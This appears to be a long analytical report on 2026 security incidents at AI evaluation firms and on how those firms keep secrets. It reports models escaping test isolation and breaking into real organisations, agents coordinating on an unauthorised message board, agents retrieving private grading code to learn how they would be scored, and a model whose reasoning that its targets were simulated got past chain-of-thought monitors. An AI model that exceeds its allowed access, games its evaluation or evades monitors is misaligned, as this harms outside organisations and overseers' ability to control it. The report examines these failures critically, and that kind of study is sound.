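AI developers had more reason to worry about their training methods. The Next Web, citing *Wired*, reported that the stolen material might reveal Mercor's clients' training strategies and how they chose and labelled their data. Mercor maintains that the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers do the work on their own platforms. It shared each customer's findings with that customer privately, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

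The developers responded differently:

- Meta paused its work with Mercor, which a spokesperson confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* in April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. It later said that it had ended the work after a security review, as teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported.
- OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects.
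- Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure by early April.

Mercor said in a statement on June 25 that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with the company over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's account, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

Meta is the only large customer known to have left Mercor after hackers stole its data. Many more customers had pulled back from Scale AI after Meta invested in it, though no theft was reported there. Customers may have worried more about a rival's lasting stake in a supplier than about a security flaw the supplier could fix. Meta may also have found it easier than others to leave Mercor because it owns part of Scale.

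### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a group of large companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could secure their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

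Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, or whether it still had access or had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

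The rest comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how it got in or what else it did. In longer extracts from the story on Slashdot, the source describes a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. One person involved had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work evaluating the company's models. The group combined this access with an educated guess about where Mythos was online.

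The source also said that the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks and used Mythos for things like building simple websites, to keep Anthropic from noticing. The group supposedly had access to other unreleased Anthropic models too. The source seems to be the contract worker, judging from the wording of the extracts. If so, the source was well placed to know how the group got in, but also had an interest in making the group's behaviour sound harmless.

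Bloomberg did not name the contractor, which may not be an evaluation firm in the sense used here, because "evaluating" a model can also mean rating its everyday answers for use in training. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* describes Anthropic's vendors as companies that help it develop its models, which fits a data supplier at least as well as a safety tester. If the source's account is accurate, the incident is still a case of insider risk, because the group relied on access that somebody had legitimately received for evaluation work.

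### How the Mercor data reportedly helped

The Discord group guessed the model's location using the format Anthropic had used for its other models. According to Bloomberg's source, the Mercor breach had revealed that format. The group itself does not seem to have stolen the information from Mercor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the theft to other hackers. How the information reached the group is not public, and neither Mercor nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed the connection.

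Few companies would rank a naming format among the things they most need to protect, and this one would have been useless without a working login. But the contract worker reportedly had a login, and the group was using Mythos only eight days after the intruder's last known access to Mercor. Hurel and colleagues warn that low-risk information can help an attacker take the next step. That warning applies here, but the naming format and the login came from different suppliers, so neither supplier could have seen the whole risk by looking only at its own files.

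The account also suggests a weakness on Anthropic's side. If the worker's permission had covered only named models, guessing Mythos's location correctly should not have been enough to open it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's. Anthropic has not published enough to settle the question.

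### What the cases have in common

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Time to detection | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Unknown, apparently looking for API keys | A researcher's personal cloud server | About three weeks | Use of public models worth about $600,000 |
| METR, May | Hackers who seemed to want money | Attempts through stolen passwords, phishing and public websites | Unclear; METR received a warning | None known |
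| Mercor, March | TeamPCP planted the code; Lapsus$ claimed the data | Tampered software from another supplier | Up to about a week | Experts' personal data and some customer information; the hackers claimed four terabytes |
| Mythos Preview, April | Online group interested in unreleased models | Reportedly a contract worker's access and a guessed location | Unclear; Bloomberg reported it after two weeks | Unauthorised use of a restricted model |

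The attackers all tried to get in through peripheral points: a personal server, a public website, a contractor, or third-party software. Strong protection around the most sensitive files would not have prevented the March theft from METR, and it might not have prevented the use of Mythos either. In both cases the intruders had working credentials, and their activity looked normal because METR was used to heavy traffic and the Mythos group reportedly kept to mundane tasks on purpose.

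Outsiders also often detected the problems. METR found the March theft itself, but a tip alerted it to the May campaign, and an independent researcher found its bug. Anthropic has not said whether it knew about the Mythos group before Bloomberg did.

Breaches at outside suppliers do not show that suppliers are less secure than developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that details of Mythos leaked through a publicly accessible database before the model was announced. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to the model, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily a Discord group had got in.

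None of these attackers is known to have worked for a government. That is weak evidence that governments are not trying, because a spy who copied a few transcripts would try to avoid the attention these cases received. METR chose to describe its incidents, someone involved in the Mythos case talked to a reporter, and Lapsus$ advertised what it had taken from Mercor. Even victims of conspicuous attacks often stay quiet. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM, but SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks, described it as the first to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

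These cases are too few to show how often breaches happen. Suppose that none of the seven evaluators listed earlier lost sensitive material in 2026, and that each would have noticed and announced a loss. If each had an independent 5% chance of a loss that year, all seven would avoid a loss about 70% of the time. If each had a 35% chance, all seven would still do so about 5% of the time. A year without losses would therefore rule out only very high risks, and nobody outside the evaluators can be sure that 2026 was such a year.

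## What happened when one testing mistake reached four AI companies?

The intruders in the METR and Mercor cases were people. During the same months, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the open internet in tests run by Irregular and entered the systems of real organisations. Irregular now attributes all the incidents to the same fault.

### How the models got out

Irregular was running capture-the-flag exercises set in the networks of fictional companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had some safeguards switched off, and their instructions said they had no internet access, although they did. The models entered real systems, mostly with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords or using exposed credentials, and in some cases copied or altered data.

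One exercise had a second flaw. The name Irregular had invented for the target company matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check for this, but the domain was little known and they missed it. Some models targeted the real company instead of the simulated one.

Irregular traces the trouble to "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. The open connection must have affected more than one exercise. Irregular may have meant the name clash, which affected several clients, since it acknowledges that different models attacked the same domain. Anthropic and Google each reported three organisations and OpenAI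 and Meta one each, but adding these figures won't give a reliable count of the victims because some may be the same organisation.

The companies also describe the cause differently. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its partner. A source told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls. These accounts imply different remedies. A forgotten setting is Irregular's error, but more care by its engineers might not have prevented the mistake if the two sides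 had different ideas of what the setting should be. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and agree on it with the client, which suggests that misunderstanding played some part.

### How rare the incidents were

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found the three incidents in six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six hit the same organisation. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". The two figures are compatible but not directly comparable, because Anthropic's total may include tests that Irregular did not build.

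In August, Anthropic staff gathering material for METR found a set of runs that also had internet access but that an AI agent had missed when searching the transcripts. These runs included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks.

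Even a rate below 1 in 10,000 can produce incidents, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release. If the chance of an incident were exactly 1 in 10,000 per run and runs were independent, a company that ordered 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. If four companies each ordered 5,000 runs from the same evaluator in the same faulty environment, the chance of at least one incident among them would be about 86%.

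### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April to July | Other Claude models, Google's Gemini (May) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (early July) do the same; OpenAI has not dated its incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a separate break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
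| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its transcripts, halts its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular tells Meta and Google |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4–5 | OpenAI and then Meta disclose their incidents |
| August 7 | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected |
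| Later in August | Irregular's own account is public |
| September | Anthropic adds the January incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three incidents |

Reports differ on who told whom. Anthropic says it notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular told Sabin that "relevant labs were notified in late July", and in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Constantin took this to mean that Irregular had told all four companies. The dates fit together if Anthropic found the problem and told Irregular, which then told the other three. OpenAI (2026) dates its notice from Irregular to July 29. Meta also said it had heard from Irregular, according to 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) puts Google's notice at the end of July.

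Nobody had noticed anything for about six months before that. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations it tried to contact, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### What sharing an evaluator changed

The same mistake recurred across the four competitors only because they shared an evaluator. If they had used four separate evaluators, one evaluator's open connection would have affected one company. This is the shared flaw from the earlier worked example, except that the secrets at risk belonged to outsiders.

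Sharing an evaluator also sped up the response. Once Anthropic had reported the problem, Irregular could check its other clients' runs, and within two days OpenAI heard about an incident it had apparently not found itself. With separate evaluators, each company would have had to search its own transcripts, as Anthropic urged other developers to do. But Irregular could have seen the pattern as early as January and had missed it. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, the connection might have stayed open longer.

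The public learned of the incidents much later than Irregular's clients did. OpenAI knew by August 4 that Irregular had related incidents with other developers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that three days later, a spokesperson for Irregular would not say whether any client besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta was affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google. The Irish Times reported that Google thought the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

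Irregular says it timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. But it published the report in August, and Google did not comment until September 18. Elsewhere in the report, Irregular says it wanted to let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures first, which is closer to what happened. A reader in August could reasonably have concluded that no more companies were involved. Irregular was probably bound by confidentiality, as METR is in its work for OpenAI, though Irregular's contracts are not public. An evaluator in that position can warn every client privately, but it can't give the public a full account until all the clients involved agree.

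On August 7, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter with a long list of questions. It mentioned the similar breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but did not mention Google. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would suggest something about the models, whereas one badly configured environment suggests poor management of a supplier. The public could not properly weigh these readings for seven weeks because it lacked a full list of the companies involved.

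Irregular accidentally ran competing companies' models, some of them unreleased, against the same real website, so it could compare how readily each one attacked and whether it stopped. Each developer knows how its own model behaved, but only Irregular can make the full comparison unless its clients have shared transcripts with one another.

Irregular does not seem to have lost business over the mistake. Its co-founder, Omer Nevo, said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. Nevo has an obvious interest in saying so, but no client has publicly announced that it is leaving. Developers may forgive a mistake more readily than a conflict of interest like Scale AI's, or they may have no suitable alternative.

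### Irregular's defence and its critics

Irregular argues that some tests need the internet because real attackers use it, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Lahav made the same case in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, saying that testers have to get close to the threat they are worried about to measure a model's abilities. That is a good argument for deliberately running some tests online, but it does not excuse these incidents, because the clients thought the tests were offline and told their models so. Nobody deliberately accepted the risk or limited what the models could access.

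In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Blunt Rochester wrote that misconfigurations were unacceptable "when the stakes are this high" and called for federal testing standards. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival evaluator Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and suggested that following every existing best practice might no longer be enough. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off all internet access until it had a new way to contain models.

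Irregular's second defence is that the incidents were hard to spot. They usually came late in a simulation, after hundreds of exchanges. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything a model is supposed to be doing. Lahav cited time pressure as well, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Anthropic's figures make this defence more plausible. The runs in its four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so nobody could have read thousands of such transcripts in three days. METR had a similar problem in March, when a thief's heavy use of METR's key looked like a normal evaluation.

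But nobody needed to understand the attacks to catch this fault, because a network that should have no outside connections needs only an alarm that goes off when there is one. The short deadlines also don't explain why nobody found the open connection in the weeks and months after each test. Anthropic accepts part of the blame. It says that checking the internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped, and that both sides could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

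Irregular also says the incidents show nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most advanced models could have broken into it. It stated that no "sophisticated cyber action" took place. Martin found this at odds with Anthropic's account that one model, Claude Mythos 5, went to "extensive lengths" to publish a malicious software package.

In July Anthropic took a view close to Irregular's, describing the incidents as nearer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.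 Google does not regard its own incidents as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), and its model did stop once it had worked out that the companies were real. Irregular's claim may therefore be right about the break-in skills the models showed, but it is wrong about their judgement.

It is hard to tell how well Irregular has fixed the problem. The company says it corrected the fault before Anthropic's announcement, but it gave few details, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It has promised a white paper on safe testing, but the paper still had no publication date in early November.

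### Two incidents without Irregular

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same week that Anthropic was calling Irregular. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28, with the models' cyber classifiers disabled and internet access switched on so that they could download tools. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

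AISI's rate of one run in twelve is not comparable with Irregular's much lower rate, because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI's models also knew they could use the internet, and their instructions did not explain how they were allowed to use it, which AISI thinks may have contributed. AISI caught the problem much sooner. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI's deliberate, monitored internet access led to less known damage than Irregular's accidental, unmonitored access, though AISI's models were also easier to notice because they were active more often.

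In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models actually escaped from an isolated test environment, using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole confidential information. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. It judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation would score them, not to steal the answers.

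### Why a model under test threatens evaluation data

Insider risk usually refers to employees and contractors, but Irregular now says that organisations should also include models in their threat planning, as a different kind of insider. The evaluator puts the model inside the test environment, gives it tools and often credentials, and asks it to find weaknesses. In cyber tests, the evaluator may also remove safeguards that would restrain the model elsewhere. An employee with the same access would have passed an interview and perhaps a background check. Unlike a single employee, a model may also run as thousands of copies, and each run is another chance for something to go wrong.

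A model trying to score well has a reason to take the information its evaluator most needs to hide. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer during METR's test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about scoring. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The information was useful to these models in the tests themselves, so none of them needed a buyer for it.

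A model can also expose data it isn't trying to obtain. In the UK tests, one developer's agent left an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub where anyone could find it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a competitor's model, found and used it. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried and failed to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet. The token was not a key to an AI model, but a thief who searches the internet for exposed AI keys, as METR's thief probably did, could use one whether a researcher or a model had left it there.

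Monitoring a model's reasoning is not always enough to catch dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents tested but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

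The comparison with a human insider has limits. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise, and Irregular has no evidence that clients' data leaked. Newer models may also behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. Anthropic doubts how well simulation results carry over to the real world. Even at 30%, an evaluator would be unwise to keep answer keys, grading code or another client's files on any machine the model can reach.

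The incidents also gave evaluators and developers more sensitive material to protect. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted a real organisation's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, so the records of those runs may now contain that organisation's secrets. Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 run but held back others to protect the organisations affected. Anyone who stole the unreleased transcripts might learn how to break into a company that never agreed to take part in a test.

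## How do evaluation firms keep secrets, and what does secrecy cost?

Several of the 2026 incidents began with a careless mistake, and evaluators' published confidentiality rules deal mostly with carelessness. METR has described its rules in the most detail. Apollo Research and SecureBio have published shorter accounts and have somewhat different concerns.

### How METR handles an unreleased model

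METR described its controls in February 2026, a month before the theft of its API key. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", meaning restricted to one project even within METR. The levels apply to METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as to models. Chat channels and documents carry a prefix showing their level, so staff don't have to remember what is secret. Software enforces some of the rules, such as preventing anyone from sharing a document outside METR without marking it first.

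When a developer shares an unreleased model with METR, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". METR also makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code for each evaluation. Only the people working on that evaluation can open the copy, send requests to the model or read its answers. The separate copy probably helps because even a small code change, such as a new setting, could reveal that a new model exists.

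METR checks candidates' backgrounds and references before hiring them, then trains new employees one-to-one, with live mock questioning on sensitive topics. It also logs slips and near-misses, reviews what went wrong, and encourages staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. Its examples of easy slips include calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays and talking in rooms with poor soundproofing.

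METR staff log in with FIDO2, which ties each login to the genuine website, so a fake page can't capture anything reusable. Most services accept only approved devices, and METR's computers run only approved programs. A central system collects logs from most platforms and checks them for hijacked accounts and unauthorised access to data. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it.

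| Control | Mainly guards against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Six confidentiality levels | Employees who share something by mistake | An employee who ignores the label |
| Codenames | Slips, and outsiders who overhear or read a message | Anyone who can guess the developer from the timing |
| Separate code for each evaluation | Colleagues outside the project, and intruders using their accounts | A member of the project |
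| Limits on who sees transcripts | Colleagues outside the project, and intruders using their accounts | A member of the project, or an administrator |
| Mock questioning | Slips in conversation | An employee who wants to leak |
| Background checks | Dishonest applicants | An employee who becomes dishonest later |
| Secure logins and approved devices | Outsiders | Theft of anything staff keep outside METR's systems |
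| Logging | Outsiders and insiders, usually after they have acted | Misuse that looks like normal work |

METR acknowledges that its confidentiality measures are primarily meant to stop leaks in conversation and through its systems. These measures reduce the risk from dishonest insiders mainly by limiting who knows what.

Limiting how many employees know a secret can greatly reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose an evaluator has 30 employees, and each has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of deliberately leaking in a given year. If all 30 know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 14%, compared with about 2.5% if only five know it. But none of METR's published controls would reliably stop one of those five from reading a transcript for work and describing it to someone that evening.

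Since its two security incidents, METR has shortened the life of its credentials, cut back various permissions and begun monitoring for unusual use of API keys (METR, 2026). With that monitoring in place, METR might have caught the March thief sooner.

### Apollo Research and SecureBio

Apollo Research controls access in a similar way to METR but describes its approach in less detail. Under Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the highest privacy level, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. Apollo also tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. It lists access controls, physical security and logging without explaining how they work, and invites partners to ask for more detail.

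Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee for its work, unlike METR, which takes no payment from AI companies. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from companies whose models it tests or expects to test. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules mainly protect Apollo's judgement, but they also remove one reason to misuse a secret, since an employee who owns shares in a developer could profit from knowing its results early.

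SecureBio's published practices focus more on protecting its tests from its clients. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private, as a "holdout set", and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. If a model did much better on tasks that other organisations had seen, SecureBio would suspect that its developer had trained it on them. SecureBio also puts unique sequences of characters, called "canary strings", in its tests. Finding one in public or in a model's output is a sign that the test has leaked.

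When SecureBio runs its other private tests for a developer, it does not share the solutions. It reports only summary statistics, so the developer can't tell which tasks the model failed. Its contracts forbid developers from training on any part of its tests, and SecureBio says its procedures would still work if a developer broke this rule.

SecureBio's approach could leave developers without the details they need to fix a problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, suggests giving developers detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, and giving the public less. But the ministry warns that developers could use released tests to generate similar training material. It therefore thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to protect it, though evaluators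 still disagree about how much.

### What the certificates prove

METR and Apollo both refer to outside security standards. SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is a standard for reporting on how a service provider protects data. For a Type 1 report, an auditor judges whether the provider's controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

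METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is the weaker of the two types of SOC 2 report. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. It assumed, without testing, that those controls operated effectively and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts METR's platform, had suitable controls of its own.

The audit also covered only the platform METR runs its evaluations on. It excluded the sandboxes where developers try out code and other accounts that METR doesn't use for live evaluations. The auditor used only the security criteria, although SOC 2 has a separate set for confidentiality. The two overlap, and the report does describe METR's rules for sensitive data from partners, but the choice is a little surprising for an organisation whose partners worry so much about confidentiality.

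Neither of METR's 2026 incidents contradicts the auditor's opinion. The key stolen in March was on a researcher's personal server, outside the platform, and hackers probed METR's faulty website about nine months after the audit date. A developer reading the report would have learned that METR had designed its main platform sensibly, but not whether a researcher might copy a key elsewhere.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which parts of its work to include, assesses the risks and chooses controls to address them. An independent auditor checks that it has done this properly and rechecks periodically. Certification shows that a firm is managing its risks, but the firm can still accept a risk that a client would not. In November 2025 Apollo was working towards ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (a related standard for managing AI) and SOC 2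 Type 2. A Type 2 report would give clients more information than METR's Type 1 report does.

### RAND's five levels

None of these certificates measures how capable an attacker the evaluator could withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, proposes a scale for this. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, co-wrote it. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop, and gives a rough budget for each kind of attack.

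| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

The levels fit evaluators awkwardly because evaluators rarely hold weights, and METR, Apollo and SecureBio don't place themselves on the scale in their published accounts. But the scale is useful for classifying who has attacked evaluators so far. The thief who took METR's key in March seems to have been searching for any exposed key, an opportunistic attack of the kind level 2 should stop. The hackers in May targeted METR specifically and apparently wanted money, so they may have been closer to level 3.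 None of METR's known attackers has come from the top two levels, so its experience is little evidence of how it would fare against a foreign intelligence service.

If a developer protects its training methods at level 4 on this scale but describes them to an evaluator that operates at level 2, a state can attack the evaluator instead. The developer's extra spending then does little to protect what it has shared. RAND also includes insiders among the threats at level 3, and an evaluator could stop most ordinary hackers yet still be vulnerable to one of its own researchers.

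### The people who already have access

Evaluators' employees are learning more as their access improves. Testing a model through an API shows them how it behaves, but with an employee's access they may also learn how the company trained it and what it plans to build next. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving "employee-like access" to the company in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

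Some evaluators will later work for a rival of a developer whose models they tested. Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research co-wrote the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2025, and both later joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, and developers need people who know how to test models. But a researcher who has learned that a training method failed at one company can avoid it at the next without copying a file, and a breach of a confidentiality agreement would be hard to prove. California, where METR is based, also does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

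Small firms have a harder time keeping clients' secrets apart. METR had about 30 staff when it prepared its audit report. A firm of that size may need the same few specialists to test one developer's model and then a competitor's a few months later. Even if the firm keeps the files separate, the specialists will remember what they learned from both.

METR's staff also mix with the people whose companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, which helps explain its warnings about soundproofing and meeting-room displays. Gyges is mainly concerned with METR's independence, but these ties also create more opportunities for accidental leaks.

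Prediction markets are even harder to police, because an employee can bet from a personal phone without using the employer's systems. METR warns its staff about these markets. Apollo's published rule about financial interests would clearly cover shares in a developer, but it is less clear whether the rule would cover a bet on when that developer will release a model.

METR, Apollo and SecureBio describe no case of an employee selling or betting on test results in these published accounts, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. METR's account of its 2026 security incidents covered only attacks by outsiders, its log of slips is private, and an employer might prefer to deal with a dishonest employee quietly. The closest public parallel is the contract worker whose access reportedly helped the Mythos group, though that involved the use of a model rather than the sale of test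 results.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

So far, secrecy has mostly inconvenienced evaluators and their clients. It also disadvantages readers of evaluations, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in November 2026 is the clearest example. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the public report.

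Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

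The public can still examine METR's analysis of benchmark scores. METR's central estimate from these scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was similarly uncertain about its overall conclusion and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers who want to narrow these ranges or dispute the 80% figure don't have the evidence METR relied on most.

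Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that the full evidence made a stronger case than the public part. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. This makes the redactions more harmful, because a second opinion is most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all.

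METR's access also revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public statements had obscured. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

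The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised to watch for an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It is hard to see how learning that Anthropic was less sure of its figure than it sounded could have helped a rival build a better model. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out uncertainty that readers needed to know about.

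### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's staff to explain its systems and answer questions. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

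OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling policies. It did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It also insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

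The researchers published a four-page letter disputing this on October 8, and each added a separate explanation:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he replied, was his job.
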